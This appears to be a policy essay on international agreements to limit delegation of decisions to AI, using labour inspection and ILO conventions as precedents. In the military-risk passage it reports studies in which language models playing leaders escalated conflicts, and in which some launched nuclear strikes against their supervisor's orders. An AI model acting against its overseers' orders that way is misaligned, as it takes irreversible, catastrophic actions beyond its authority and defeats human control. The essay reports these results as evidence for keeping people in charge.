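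Military rivals have agreed to limit weapons that both wanted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the United States and the Soviet Union kept seeking a nuclear advantage until the race made both less safe, and then agreed to restrict missile defences and abolish a whole class of missiles. They argue that AI will be harder to control because private companies lead its development, it needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and it may change considerably while diplomats negotiate. Even the nuclear agreements have not lasted. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

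### Changing course later

Governments could reverse a change in working hours quickly, because the workers and their skills were still there and a new rule was enough. Italy, for example, restricted its extra working hour of 1926 after seven months.

Delegation to AI may be harder to undo than a cut in labour standards. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can replace them. If hospitals stopped training radiologists, a government that decided ten years later to require a human diagnosis would find too few people able to make one. Grey and Segerie describe a similar loss of skill and judgment, in which each decision to rely on AI is sensible by itself but makes it a little harder to manage without AI later. They also mention the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before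 anyone knows its effects, but society depends on it by the time those effects are clear.

The people who wanted to change course might also have less power to insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI to one funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to its citizens. Paying people an income out of AI profits would relieve their poverty but make them more dependent on the government. Match workers and textile workers could at least strike, because their employers needed them.

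Switching to AI is easier than switching back, which gives cautious firms and governments a reason to wait while nobody knows how well AI will perform. A company that keeps its staff can still buy AI next year, but one that has dismissed them may struggle to rebuild the team. The ease of switching to AI also makes an agreement to limit its use more fragile. A country that abandoned a limit might need only software and computing power it already had, so its partners would have little time to respond, even if they could detect the breach.

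### When restraint pays for itself

The first formula ignores the cost of checking AI's work and of correcting its mistakes. A fuller version of what a firm pays for each delegated task is

cost of delegating = price of AI + cost of checking + extra errors × damage the firm must pay for

Suppose an insurer pays $50 for a person to decide a claim. AI does the work for $5, and checking the result costs $10. If AI makes serious mistakes on two more claims per hundred than a person does, and each mistake costs the insurer $1,000, the mistakes add $20 per claim. The total is $35, so the insurer saves money by delegating. If each mistake costs $3,000, the total is $75, and the insurer saves money by keeping the person, whatever its competitors do.

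The result changes if the insurer doesn't pay for all of the damage. If it bears only a quarter of a $3,000 loss, mistakes cost it an average of $15 per claim, and its total cost per claim falls to $30. Delegating then saves the insurer $20 per claim, but the total cost to everyone is $25 higher than when a person decided the claim. Liability law can therefore partly substitute for a treaty by making firms that delegate carelessly pay for the harm.

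Drug companies compete intensely but rarely race to cut safety testing. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who can refuse a new drug, the risk of enormous damages, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a good record. Most uses of AI have little of this protection. Liability deters a company only when it expects to pay more in damages than it saves by cutting safety. Grey and Segerie recall that Ford calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall, and kept making the car.

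In some fields, competition over AI delegation is an assurance game, in which restraint benefits each competitor only if the others are restrained too. Courts often judge negligence partly by what is customary in a trade. If most hospitals have a doctor check the AI's diagnoses, a hospital that drops the check takes a serious legal risk. If no hospital has the check, patients will find it harder to prove that any one hospital was careless. Each hospital might therefore prefer to keep the check as long as the others do.

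The decision to launch nuclear weapons probably has a similar structure. No government wants a software fault to start a war, but a government that believes its enemy's automated system can strike within minutes may think its own officers are too slow. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which five language models, acting as military or foreign policy leaders, all escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly and occasionally with nuclear weapons. A later study of twelve models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem. Newer models might behave differently, but such results give each side its own reason to keep people in charge.

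*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be self-defeating. A system powerful enough to give the United States a decisive advantage over other states would also threaten American democracy, so even the winner might lose what it was trying to defend. In the earlier games, this lowers the payoff from undercutting a restrained rival. Leaders who expected to control the system might disagree, and the argument applies much less to an ordinary firm replacing its accountants with AI.

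Errors will be a weaker reason for restraint if AI becomes more reliable. In the insurance example with full liability for a $3,000 loss, suppose AI's extra mistakes fall from two per hundred claims to two per thousand. The cost of delegating drops from $75 to $21, and the insurer no longer has a reason to keep the person. Better liability law would not prevent this, and for most insurance claims there may be no reason to prevent it. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose influence because AI does their work well. Where that is the danger, a government would have to accept a real economic loss to keep people involved.

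### What delegation yielded in 2026

By mid-2026 large companies were using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, much more widely than a year before. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organizations with yearly revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

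Most of this use is still narrow. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports from the same survey that 12 per cent of all respondents were scaling agents in information technology, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Most of the competition that worried the ILO's founders was in manufacturing, so the pressure to delegate does not yet seem strongest in the industries where labour standards were under the most pressure.

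The financial gains seem to have grown more slowly than the use of agents. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026), an article on the same survey, describes the value companies get from AI as holding steady. This is limited evidence against large savings, because competing firms that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. But the smaller organizations were not hurrying to catch up, which we would expect them to do if delegation already made firms 27 per cent cheaper to run.

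FM magazine reports that operating costs were constraining the use of AI at several companies, though most organizations planned to invest more. Cheaper computing would not necessarily remove this constraint. If the price per unit fell by 80 per cent but an agent used five times as many units to finish a job, the job would cost the same. The ratio in the delegation formula therefore has to compare the cost of finished work, including checking, with what a person would cost.

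The survey has limits. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, companies described their own progress, and scaling an agent does not necessarily mean replacing anyone. For now, its results fit the contrary case better than the pessimistic one, but the pessimistic case is mainly about what happens as AI improves, which a survey of current use cannot test.

If a firm could delegate 5 per cent of its tasks to AI at half the human cost, holding back would mean giving up savings equal to 1.5 per cent of its costs. That is about what the ordinary labour rule in the earlier example would cost it, so governments could probably agree to a limit on much the same terms as a labour convention. The limit would be much harder to keep if the firm could later delegate half its tasks at a tenth of the human cost.

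## Checking compliance: factory inspection and AI decisions inside firms

Governments that agreed to limit delegation to AI would have to find out whether firms kept to the limit. In an assurance game, a country wants this information before it restrains itself, and in a prisoner's dilemma nobody can punish cheating without it. Labour inspectors have checked whether factories obey labour law since the nineteenth century, so their powers and failures are a reasonable place to start.

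### What a labour inspector may do

The ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)* requires each state that ratifies it to maintain a system for inspecting industrial workplaces. By May 2016, 145 states had ratified it, according to a list printed with the ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*. The list includes India, Germany, Japan and Bangladesh, but not the United States or China.

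Under the convention, an inspector may:

- enter any workplace liable to inspection, without notice and at any hour of the day or night
- question the employer and the staff, alone or in front of witnesses
- demand and copy any document that labour law requires the employer to keep
- take samples of materials for analysis
- order changes to dangerous equipment, with immediate effect if the danger is imminent.

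This is more freedom than port inspectors have, since they normally must stop if the ship's papers are in order. Factory inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect and from their own government, so the convention gives them stable employment that a change of government cannot end and forbids them any financial interest in the firms they supervise. They must keep a complainant's identity secret from the employer, and must not even reveal that a complaint led to the visit. National law must provide adequate penalties, but inspectors can choose to warn or advise instead of starting proceedings.

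Each country's inspectorate must also publish a yearly report and send it to the ILO, with figures on staff, visits, violations and penalties. A competitor that doubts whether a country enforces its labour law can look up how often inspectors visited workplaces there.

### Visits per inspector

The convention requires only a "sufficient" number of inspectors. The ILO later set benchmarks, which ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, lists by type of economy. The last column of the table shows what these benchmarks mean in practice, assuming that the average workplace has 20 workers and that an inspector makes 200 visits a year.

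| Type of economy | Workers per inspector | Time between visits to a workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialized market economy | 10,000 | 2.5 years |
| Transition economy | 20,000 | 5 years |
| Less developed country | 40,000 | 10 years |

Many countries were far below these benchmarks when the ILO set them, and some still report low numbers. The ILO data series *Inspectors per 10'000 employed persons*, last updated in early 2024, lists about 1.1 inspectors per 10,000 workers for Armenia and between 0.18 and 0.41 for Argentina, depending on the year. Argentina's average is one inspector for about 32,000 workers, but that figure comes from a single employment registration plan and may leave out inspectors who work for other authorities.

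### When a penalty deters

The shipowner's calculation about underpaying a crew also applies to factories. A firm that thinks only about money will obey a rule if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a factory saves $30,000 a year by neglecting its fire alarms and exits. Inspectors visit once every two and a half years, a 40 per cent chance in any year, and notice the problem half the time. The yearly chance of detection is therefore 20 per cent, and the penalty has to exceed $150,000 to deter the breach. If inspectors visit once in ten years, the chance of detection falls to 5 per cent and the penalty has to exceed $600,000. Few courts would fine a small factory that much, and a factory worth $200,000 could not pay.

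Many employers obey the law for other reasons, such as conscience or fear of an accident, so this calculation predicts too much cheating. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Doubling the number of visits has the same effect on this factory as doubling the fine, but the extra visits may also reveal problems the owner did not know about.

There is good evidence from California that inspection works. The state safety agency inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these with similar eligible workplaces it did not choose. They reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors usually go where conditions are worst, but random selection kept that from biasing the comparison. California's inspectors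 can also impose fines and expect to collect them, so inspection may achieve less in places where inspectors cannot.

### Rana Plaza

Bangladesh ratified the inspection convention in 1972. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered their workers back in.

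Private auditors working for Western buyers had visited at least two of the factories in the building. These social audits covered matters such as wages, hours and child labour, but did not include an engineer's examination of the structure. The previous September, a fire in Karachi had killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a factory certified for good working conditions only weeks earlier. An auditor paid by a factory or its customer also risks losing business by reporting something serious. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York law on hiring software, cites research on air pollution which found that both regulated firms and third-party auditors had fabricated data.

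Three weeks after the collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Unlike social audits, it had its own engineers, who inspected the factories and published their findings. It also required brands to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and a brand settled one of them for $2.3 million.

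The Accord strengthened deterrence by making engineers very likely to find structural faults and by replacing a small fine with the loss of a factory's main customers. By the time the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had fixed more than four fifths of the hazards the engineers had found. But the Accord covered only fire and building safety, and only suppliers of the brands that signed. It also relied on engineers being able to see faults such as a crack or a missing fire door, and much of what an inspector would want to know about AI is less visible.

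### Whether a firm uses AI at all

Inspectors looking for delegation to AI would need to establish whether a firm uses an AI system, how much the system shapes a decision, and whether the person who reviews the decision exercises any judgement. New York City's experience suggests that even establishing whether a firm uses a system can be hard.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for racial and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

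The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. An employer with no published audit may have no tool, may believe its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding one. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for over a year and found 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track job applications. Some of that software only stores applications, so the gap exaggerates the number of missing audits. But some employers seem to have withheld audits. Auditors told researchers that clients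 had paid for an audit and then not published it.

An employer may have a good reason not to publish its audit, because a low score gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 does not forbid it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits that *Null Compliance* examined were below 0.8.

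The fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. An employer that expects a bad audit to bring $100,000 in legal claims would gain by hiding the audit unless the chance of paying that maximum is above 18 per cent.

The chance was probably lower than that. The city relied on complaints, and the law gave its consumer and worker protection department no power to investigate without one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how state auditors later tested the system. Three quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department has since agreed to improve how it handles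 complaints and, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools.

An inspector with the powers of Convention No. 81 could learn more by asking for invoices, software licences and account records. A supplier's bill for assessing 40,000 applications would cast doubt on a claim that people read every one. But these records would not reveal a manager who pastes applications into a chatbot on her own phone. About a third of workers use AI for work, according to *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, which draws on a 2024–2025 survey of all 27 EU countries. Governments have the same difficulty with their own offices. New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

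A rule also needs a workable definition of the software it covers. The OECD surveyed 6,047 managers in six countries about "algorithmic management", meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. According to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. But the definition includes simple scheduling programs, many of which do not use AI. An inspectorate that had to examine everything this definition covers would have little time left for software that dismisses people.

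### How far the software shapes the decision

Local Law 144 applies when an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its procedure.

European law has a similar boundary. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that a firm may be able to avoid this restriction by adding a human step, even if the software's recommendation still strongly influences the decision.

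The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. On a narrow reading of Article 22, neither company made an automated decision, because the agency only produced a score and a bank employee took part in the decision on the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

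The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by dividing a decision between two firms, but it does not define "strongly". Decision logs could help an inspector measure how strongly a firm relies on the software. If a bank follows the software in 98 per cent of cases, its staff may be deferring to it, or they may agree with it because it is usually right. It would be more informative to compare people just above and just below a cut-off, because they are nearly alike in everything else.

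Suppose the software recommends a loan to anyone who scores 600 or more. If the bank lends to 92 per cent of applicants who score between 600 and 604, and to 6 per cent of those between 595 and 599, the software is in effect deciding these cases, even if a member of staff signs the letter. If the figures are 55 and 50 per cent, the staff are mostly relying on something else. The comparison requires a few hundred applicants near the cutoff and a record of each applicant's score at the time of the decision. It fails if the bank applies some other rule at exactly 600.

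### Whether the reviewer is reviewing

Even if the law requires a person to check each decision, the person may just click "approve" without reviewing it. Several rules depend on the difference between reviewing a decision and merely approving it, including the rule on "appropriate human involvement" in Article 15 of the ILO's platform convention.

Time per case is the simplest evidence of whether employees actually review AI decisions. An employee who reviews 1,200 decisions in an eight-hour day spends an average of 24 seconds on each, which may be enough to check an expense claim but not to read a disciplinary file. Long times are weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

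An inspector can also count how often reviewers reverse the software, but this number is easy to misread. Reviewers might reverse very few decisions because they are not paying attention or because the software is excellent. A high rate may not show careful review either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. If a law required reviewers to reverse, say, 5 per cent of decisions, both groups of judges would be treated as equally careful.

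A more direct way to test reviewers is to insert errors. Airports already do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. An auditor could plant 40 decisions known to be wrong among the 2,000 that reviewers are about to check. The table shows three hypothetical teams taking this test, assuming that the other 1,960 decisions are correct.

| What the team does | Sound decisions reversed | Planted errors caught | Overall reversal rate |
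|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Reverses one case in 20 at random | 98 | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Reads the files | 70 | 30 of 40 | 5% |

Two of the teams have the same reversal rate, but one catches 5 per cent of the planted errors and the other 75 per cent. With only 40 planted errors, the second team's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 per cent. With 400, the margin would shrink to about 4 points either way. The auditor would have to plant realistic errors that a human could find from the file, avoid warning the reviewers, and remove every planted case before it affected a real applicant.

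Research on how people follow automated advice suggests that many teams would do badly. In an experiment published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was not. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. These were trained specialists, so a clerk with a daily quota is unlikely to do better.

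A failed test would not always be the reviewer's fault. Unless the log includes objections, a reviewer who spots an error but lacks the authority to change the decision will look the same as one who missed it. In People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, Kaan Esendemir, who designs AI systems for companies, says that firms usually keep the final outcome but do not always track the disagreement as separate data. He is only one practitioner, but a firm with no legal duty to keep such data might well not keep it.

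### Logs and witnesses

AI use can be easier to inspect than a workshop. A factory visit shows conditions on a single day, and a manager can unlock a fire exit for the inspector and lock it again afterwards. If an employer's software logged its decisions, an inspector could copy a year of them in an afternoon and analyse them all. The employer could not alter a year of records as quickly as it could unlock a door, and the software supplier may hold its own records, which would help to expose any editing.

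Convention No. 81 lets inspectors demand only documents that the law requires employers to keep, so a government would first have to make decision logs compulsory. The logs would need to contain the software's recommendation, the final decision, the reviewer's name and the time spent on the review. Software suppliers are often abroad, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to a supplier's model and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

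The convention already contains some of the rules needed for inspecting AI. It requires governments to involve technical experts in inspections, and they can add software specialists to the fields it lists, which are medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry. Inspectors must also keep commercial secrets, even after they leave the service, which partly answers the objection that firms cannot safely show anyone how their systems work. But labour inspectors enforce laws on working conditions, so checking a bank's lending decisions would require a different inspectorate or a wider mandate for this one.

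Reviewers can tell inspectors things the logs don't record, such as whether their manager expects them to approve 150 cases an hour and whether anybody has ever got into trouble for disagreeing with the software. An inspector could interview them separately and compare their accounts with the recorded times. In the OECD's survey, 28 per cent of managers whose firms used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic. Nearly 90 per cent said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or an audit, but the survey did not test whether the safeguards worked.

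Job applicants are much weaker informants because they cannot see what happened to their application. New York's reliance on complaints was therefore a poor way to regulate hiring software, even apart from the misdirected calls. Delegating work to software also leaves fewer employees who can complain. If an insurer with 200 claims handlers keeps only two to sign off the software's decisions, an inspector has two potential informants instead of 200, and both know their employer could easily guess who talked.

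## What an international body for limits on AI delegation would need

The conventions on white phosphorus matches and the eight-hour day both came after national laws. An agreement on AI delegation could too, because a few governments already require people to make or oversee certain decisions.

### Laws that already require a person

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing claims for public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organizations that use them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to make each decision. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that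 an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers fewer decisions but is stricter about them. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, whereas ILO Convention No. 193 lets a courier ask for a review after software has closed her account. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and couriers in a country that is late will mostly have to wait for its protection.

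California's September 2026 ban on employers leaving firing decisions to AI alone may have the same weakness as the word "solely" in the EU's data protection law.

### What researchers have proposed

The Institute for Law and AI's review, *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Many aim to control dangerous AI models and take their precedents from nuclear energy or aviation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes four bodies: one to assess risks, one to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access to advanced AI, and one to carry out safety research. Its precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

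Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organization certify countries rather than companies. As the review describes the plan, each country would regulate AI through its own agency, and the organization would check whether that regulation met the international standard. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries, and against countries whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones. Companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets because they would deal with their own country's regulator rather than foreign inspectors.

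*Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) suggests a forum where public bodies, industry and academics would set standards. It does not list workers' organizations among the participants.

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang uses the ILO as a model, though only for an advisory council. Huang would give affected communities, technology developers and governments an equal voice on this council. Huang writes that the ILO gives governments, employers and workers one vote each, but governments have two of each country's four votes. The labour commission rejected equal shares in 1919 because governments would have to get the texts through their own legislatures. That objection matters less for a council that only advises.

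In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare one central body for AI with many separate ones. A central body has more power, and small countries can attend its meetings more cheaply than those of a dozen separate bodies, but it may be slow to set up and hard to correct. They cite the ILO as a warning, because it had great difficulty reforming its membership rules and procedures in the 1990s. They conclude that a well-designed body for a related set of issues could be useful, but that bad design could make it worse than the present patchwork.

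The ILO is a better precedent for limiting delegation to AI than for controlling dangerous AI models. Millions of employers can hand a decision to software, and labour inspectors are used to dealing with that many employers. Only a few companies develop the most powerful models, so inspectors could watch their data centres somewhat as nuclear plants are watched.

### A draft agreement

The table combines these laws and proposals with the labour precedents.

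| Part | Draft rule | Labour precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A person with the authority to say no must make any decision to dismiss a worker, close a worker's account, refuse a loan or public benefit, or detain someone | Convention No. 182 bans the worst forms of child labour, and each state adds its own list of hazardous jobs |
| Seats | Each country sends two government delegates and one each for industry, workers and the public | The ILO's two government delegates, one employers' and one workers' |
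| Start | 30 states with a third of world imports must ratify | The maritime convention's 30 states with 33 per cent of tonnage |
| Non-members | Members apply the rule to every decision about a person on their territory, and firms from uncertified states must prove that they comply | No more favourable treatment for ships from non-ratifying states |
| Inspection | National inspectors check firms, and an international team checks the inspectorates | Convention No. 81 and the ILO's Committee of Experts |
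| Breach | An inquiry sets a deadline, and a state that misses it loses its certificate | The ILO's commissions of inquiry and Article 33 |

The draft limits the delegation of decisions instead of work because this costs employers much less. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each cost $50,000 a year, and it dismisses 100 of them in a year. If a manager paid $50 an hour spends three hours on each case, the rule costs the firm $15,000, or 0.03 per cent of its payroll. By comparison, the firm in the earlier example gave up savings of 27 per cent of its costs by keeping people in half of its tasks when AI cost a tenth as much.

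Lending is more expensive to cover, because a large bank may handle a million applications a year. At 20 minutes each, deciding them all would take about 200 full-time staff. If the rule covered only refusals and the bank refused 30 per cent of applications, it would need about 60.

This part of the draft has a serious gap, because a firm could replace its whole accounts department with AI as long as a manager decided on each dismissal. People would remain responsible for what happens to other people, but the economy could still stop depending on human work, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The draft names a minimum set of decisions that states can add to but not reduce. This is meant to prevent states from keeping their lists short, which they can do with hazardous jobs.

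With five delegates per country, governments would have 40 per cent of the votes, and even if they all agreed they would need the support of two of the other three groups to reach a two-thirds majority. If workers and the public both supported a text, it could pass over united opposition from industry even if a third of government delegates also voted against it, whereas at the ILO a text that workers support and employers oppose fails if more than a sixth of government delegates vote against it. But it is hard to decide who should represent the public. Workers and employers can choose delegates through their unions and federations, but borrowers and benefit claimants mostly have no such organization, so a government could appoint a charity friendly to it. Industry could also stop cooperating, as the employers did at the ILO in 2012, so the supervisory committee should be able to choose its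 cases by vote when the groups cannot agree.

Such a body would also need money that no single government can withhold, as the United States has withheld its dues from the ILO. One proposal in the review, by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury, would fund a body for generative AI with unconditional payments from AI companies. Companies might still threaten to stop paying, so the law would have to require them to pay.

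A threshold for entry into force lets a cautious state ratify without being bound before enough others join, and avoids the deadlock that held up the eight-hour convention. Computing capacity would be the closest equivalent to the shipping tonnage used in the maritime convention's threshold, but so much of it is in the United States and China that they could block the agreement by staying out. Imports are a better measure, because members' power over outsiders depends on how much they buy. The drawback of a threshold is delay, since the maritime convention took more than six years to reach its own.

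Members could fairly easily apply the rule to outsiders when a decision affects someone on their own territory. If a foreign lender's software refuses a loan to a woman in Lisbon, Portugal can require a person to decide, whether or not the lender's home state has ratified. Portugal can do much less about a shirt factory abroad that lets software dismiss its staff. Trager's trade barriers would reach that factory, but customs officers could not check its dismissals, and its government might retaliate. Members can ignore the factory when it saves only 0.03 per cent of its payroll, but they might need a tariff of 37 per cent if they limited the delegation of work itself.

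National inspectors would need the powers that Convention No. 81 gives labour inspectors, and access to decision logs. A government may neglect inspection to help its exporters, so the draft adds an international team to examine the inspectorates, though the team would see mostly what its hosts chose to show it. The IAEA already sends missions that assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. The review reports an argument that these missions are a better precedent for AI than the agency's safeguards inspections, because inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. Trager and colleagues would let the international body monitor firms directly in countries whose governments cannot yet do so.

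Article 33 leaves other states to decide how to respond to a breach. Under the draft, a state that missed its deadline would automatically lose its certificate, and its firms would have to prove their compliance case by case in every member's market. Automatic penalties may deter some states from joining. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a choice between breadth and depth, and give the 2015 Paris climate agreement as an example. Its negotiators kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

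### Four objections

Treaties may be too slow for AI. Cihon and colleagues report that in 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. The ILO's platform convention took about three years from the agenda to the vote, which is quick by comparison.

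The objection is weaker against a rule about who decides than against a rule about what AI can do. A limit on the size or ability of AI models may be out of date before it takes effect, but a duty to have a person decide on dismissals means the same thing whatever the software can do. Technical details, such as what a decision log must contain, could go into an annex that members amend using the same quick procedure as the maritime convention. Huang similarly suggests starting with a general treaty and adding more demanding protocols later. Inspection is harder to speed up. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it became central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, and governments did not strengthen its verification powers until 1997.

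Military and other state uses may fall outside any agreement. Huang would leave military AI to separate treaties, and the draft does the same. The draft covers police, courts and welfare offices, but Myanmar's record on forced labour suggests that it is hard to hold a state to such a duty.

Workers may also lose their leverage as AI replaces them, and governments would then have less reason than in 1919 to give them a place. But if workers already had a place in the body's constitution, they could keep it after losing that leverage. To remove the workers' delegates from the ILO, two thirds of the conference would have to agree, and then two thirds of the member states, including five of the ten chief industrial ones. The rigidity that Cihon and colleagues criticize would in this case protect workers' votes, but governments could still ignore the texts those votes helped to pass. Unions therefore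 have good reason to seek an agreement while employers still depend on their members.

Poorer countries may object that they need the gains from AI more than anyone. At present prices, some of them would give up smaller savings than rich countries because their wages are lower. If AI does a clerk's work for $2 an hour, an employer saves 95 per cent where clerks cost $40 an hour and 50 per cent where they cost $4. The objection is much stronger where there is nobody to do the work. If the agreement later required a doctor to confirm every diagnosis, patients at a rural clinic with no doctor might get no diagnosis. The hours convention of 1919 allowed India a 60-hour week, and an AI agreement could likewise let a state postpone a rule in services where it lacks qualified staff. Without an end date, governments could use such a clause to protect any industry they liked.

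Rich countries could also share the gains. Huang proposes a fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power, and Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could give states a reason to join. China has already begun to make such offers. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

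### Political conditions in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, whereas the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety was legally enforceable. Amodei's proposals and the White House accord deal with how companies develop powerful AI, and neither limits what their customers may delegate to it.

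The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

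Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both sides agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on delegation, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not yet settled which operations count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An unwritten promise may help a little if both sides already want people in charge, but neither can learn from it what the other's commanders are allowed to automate.

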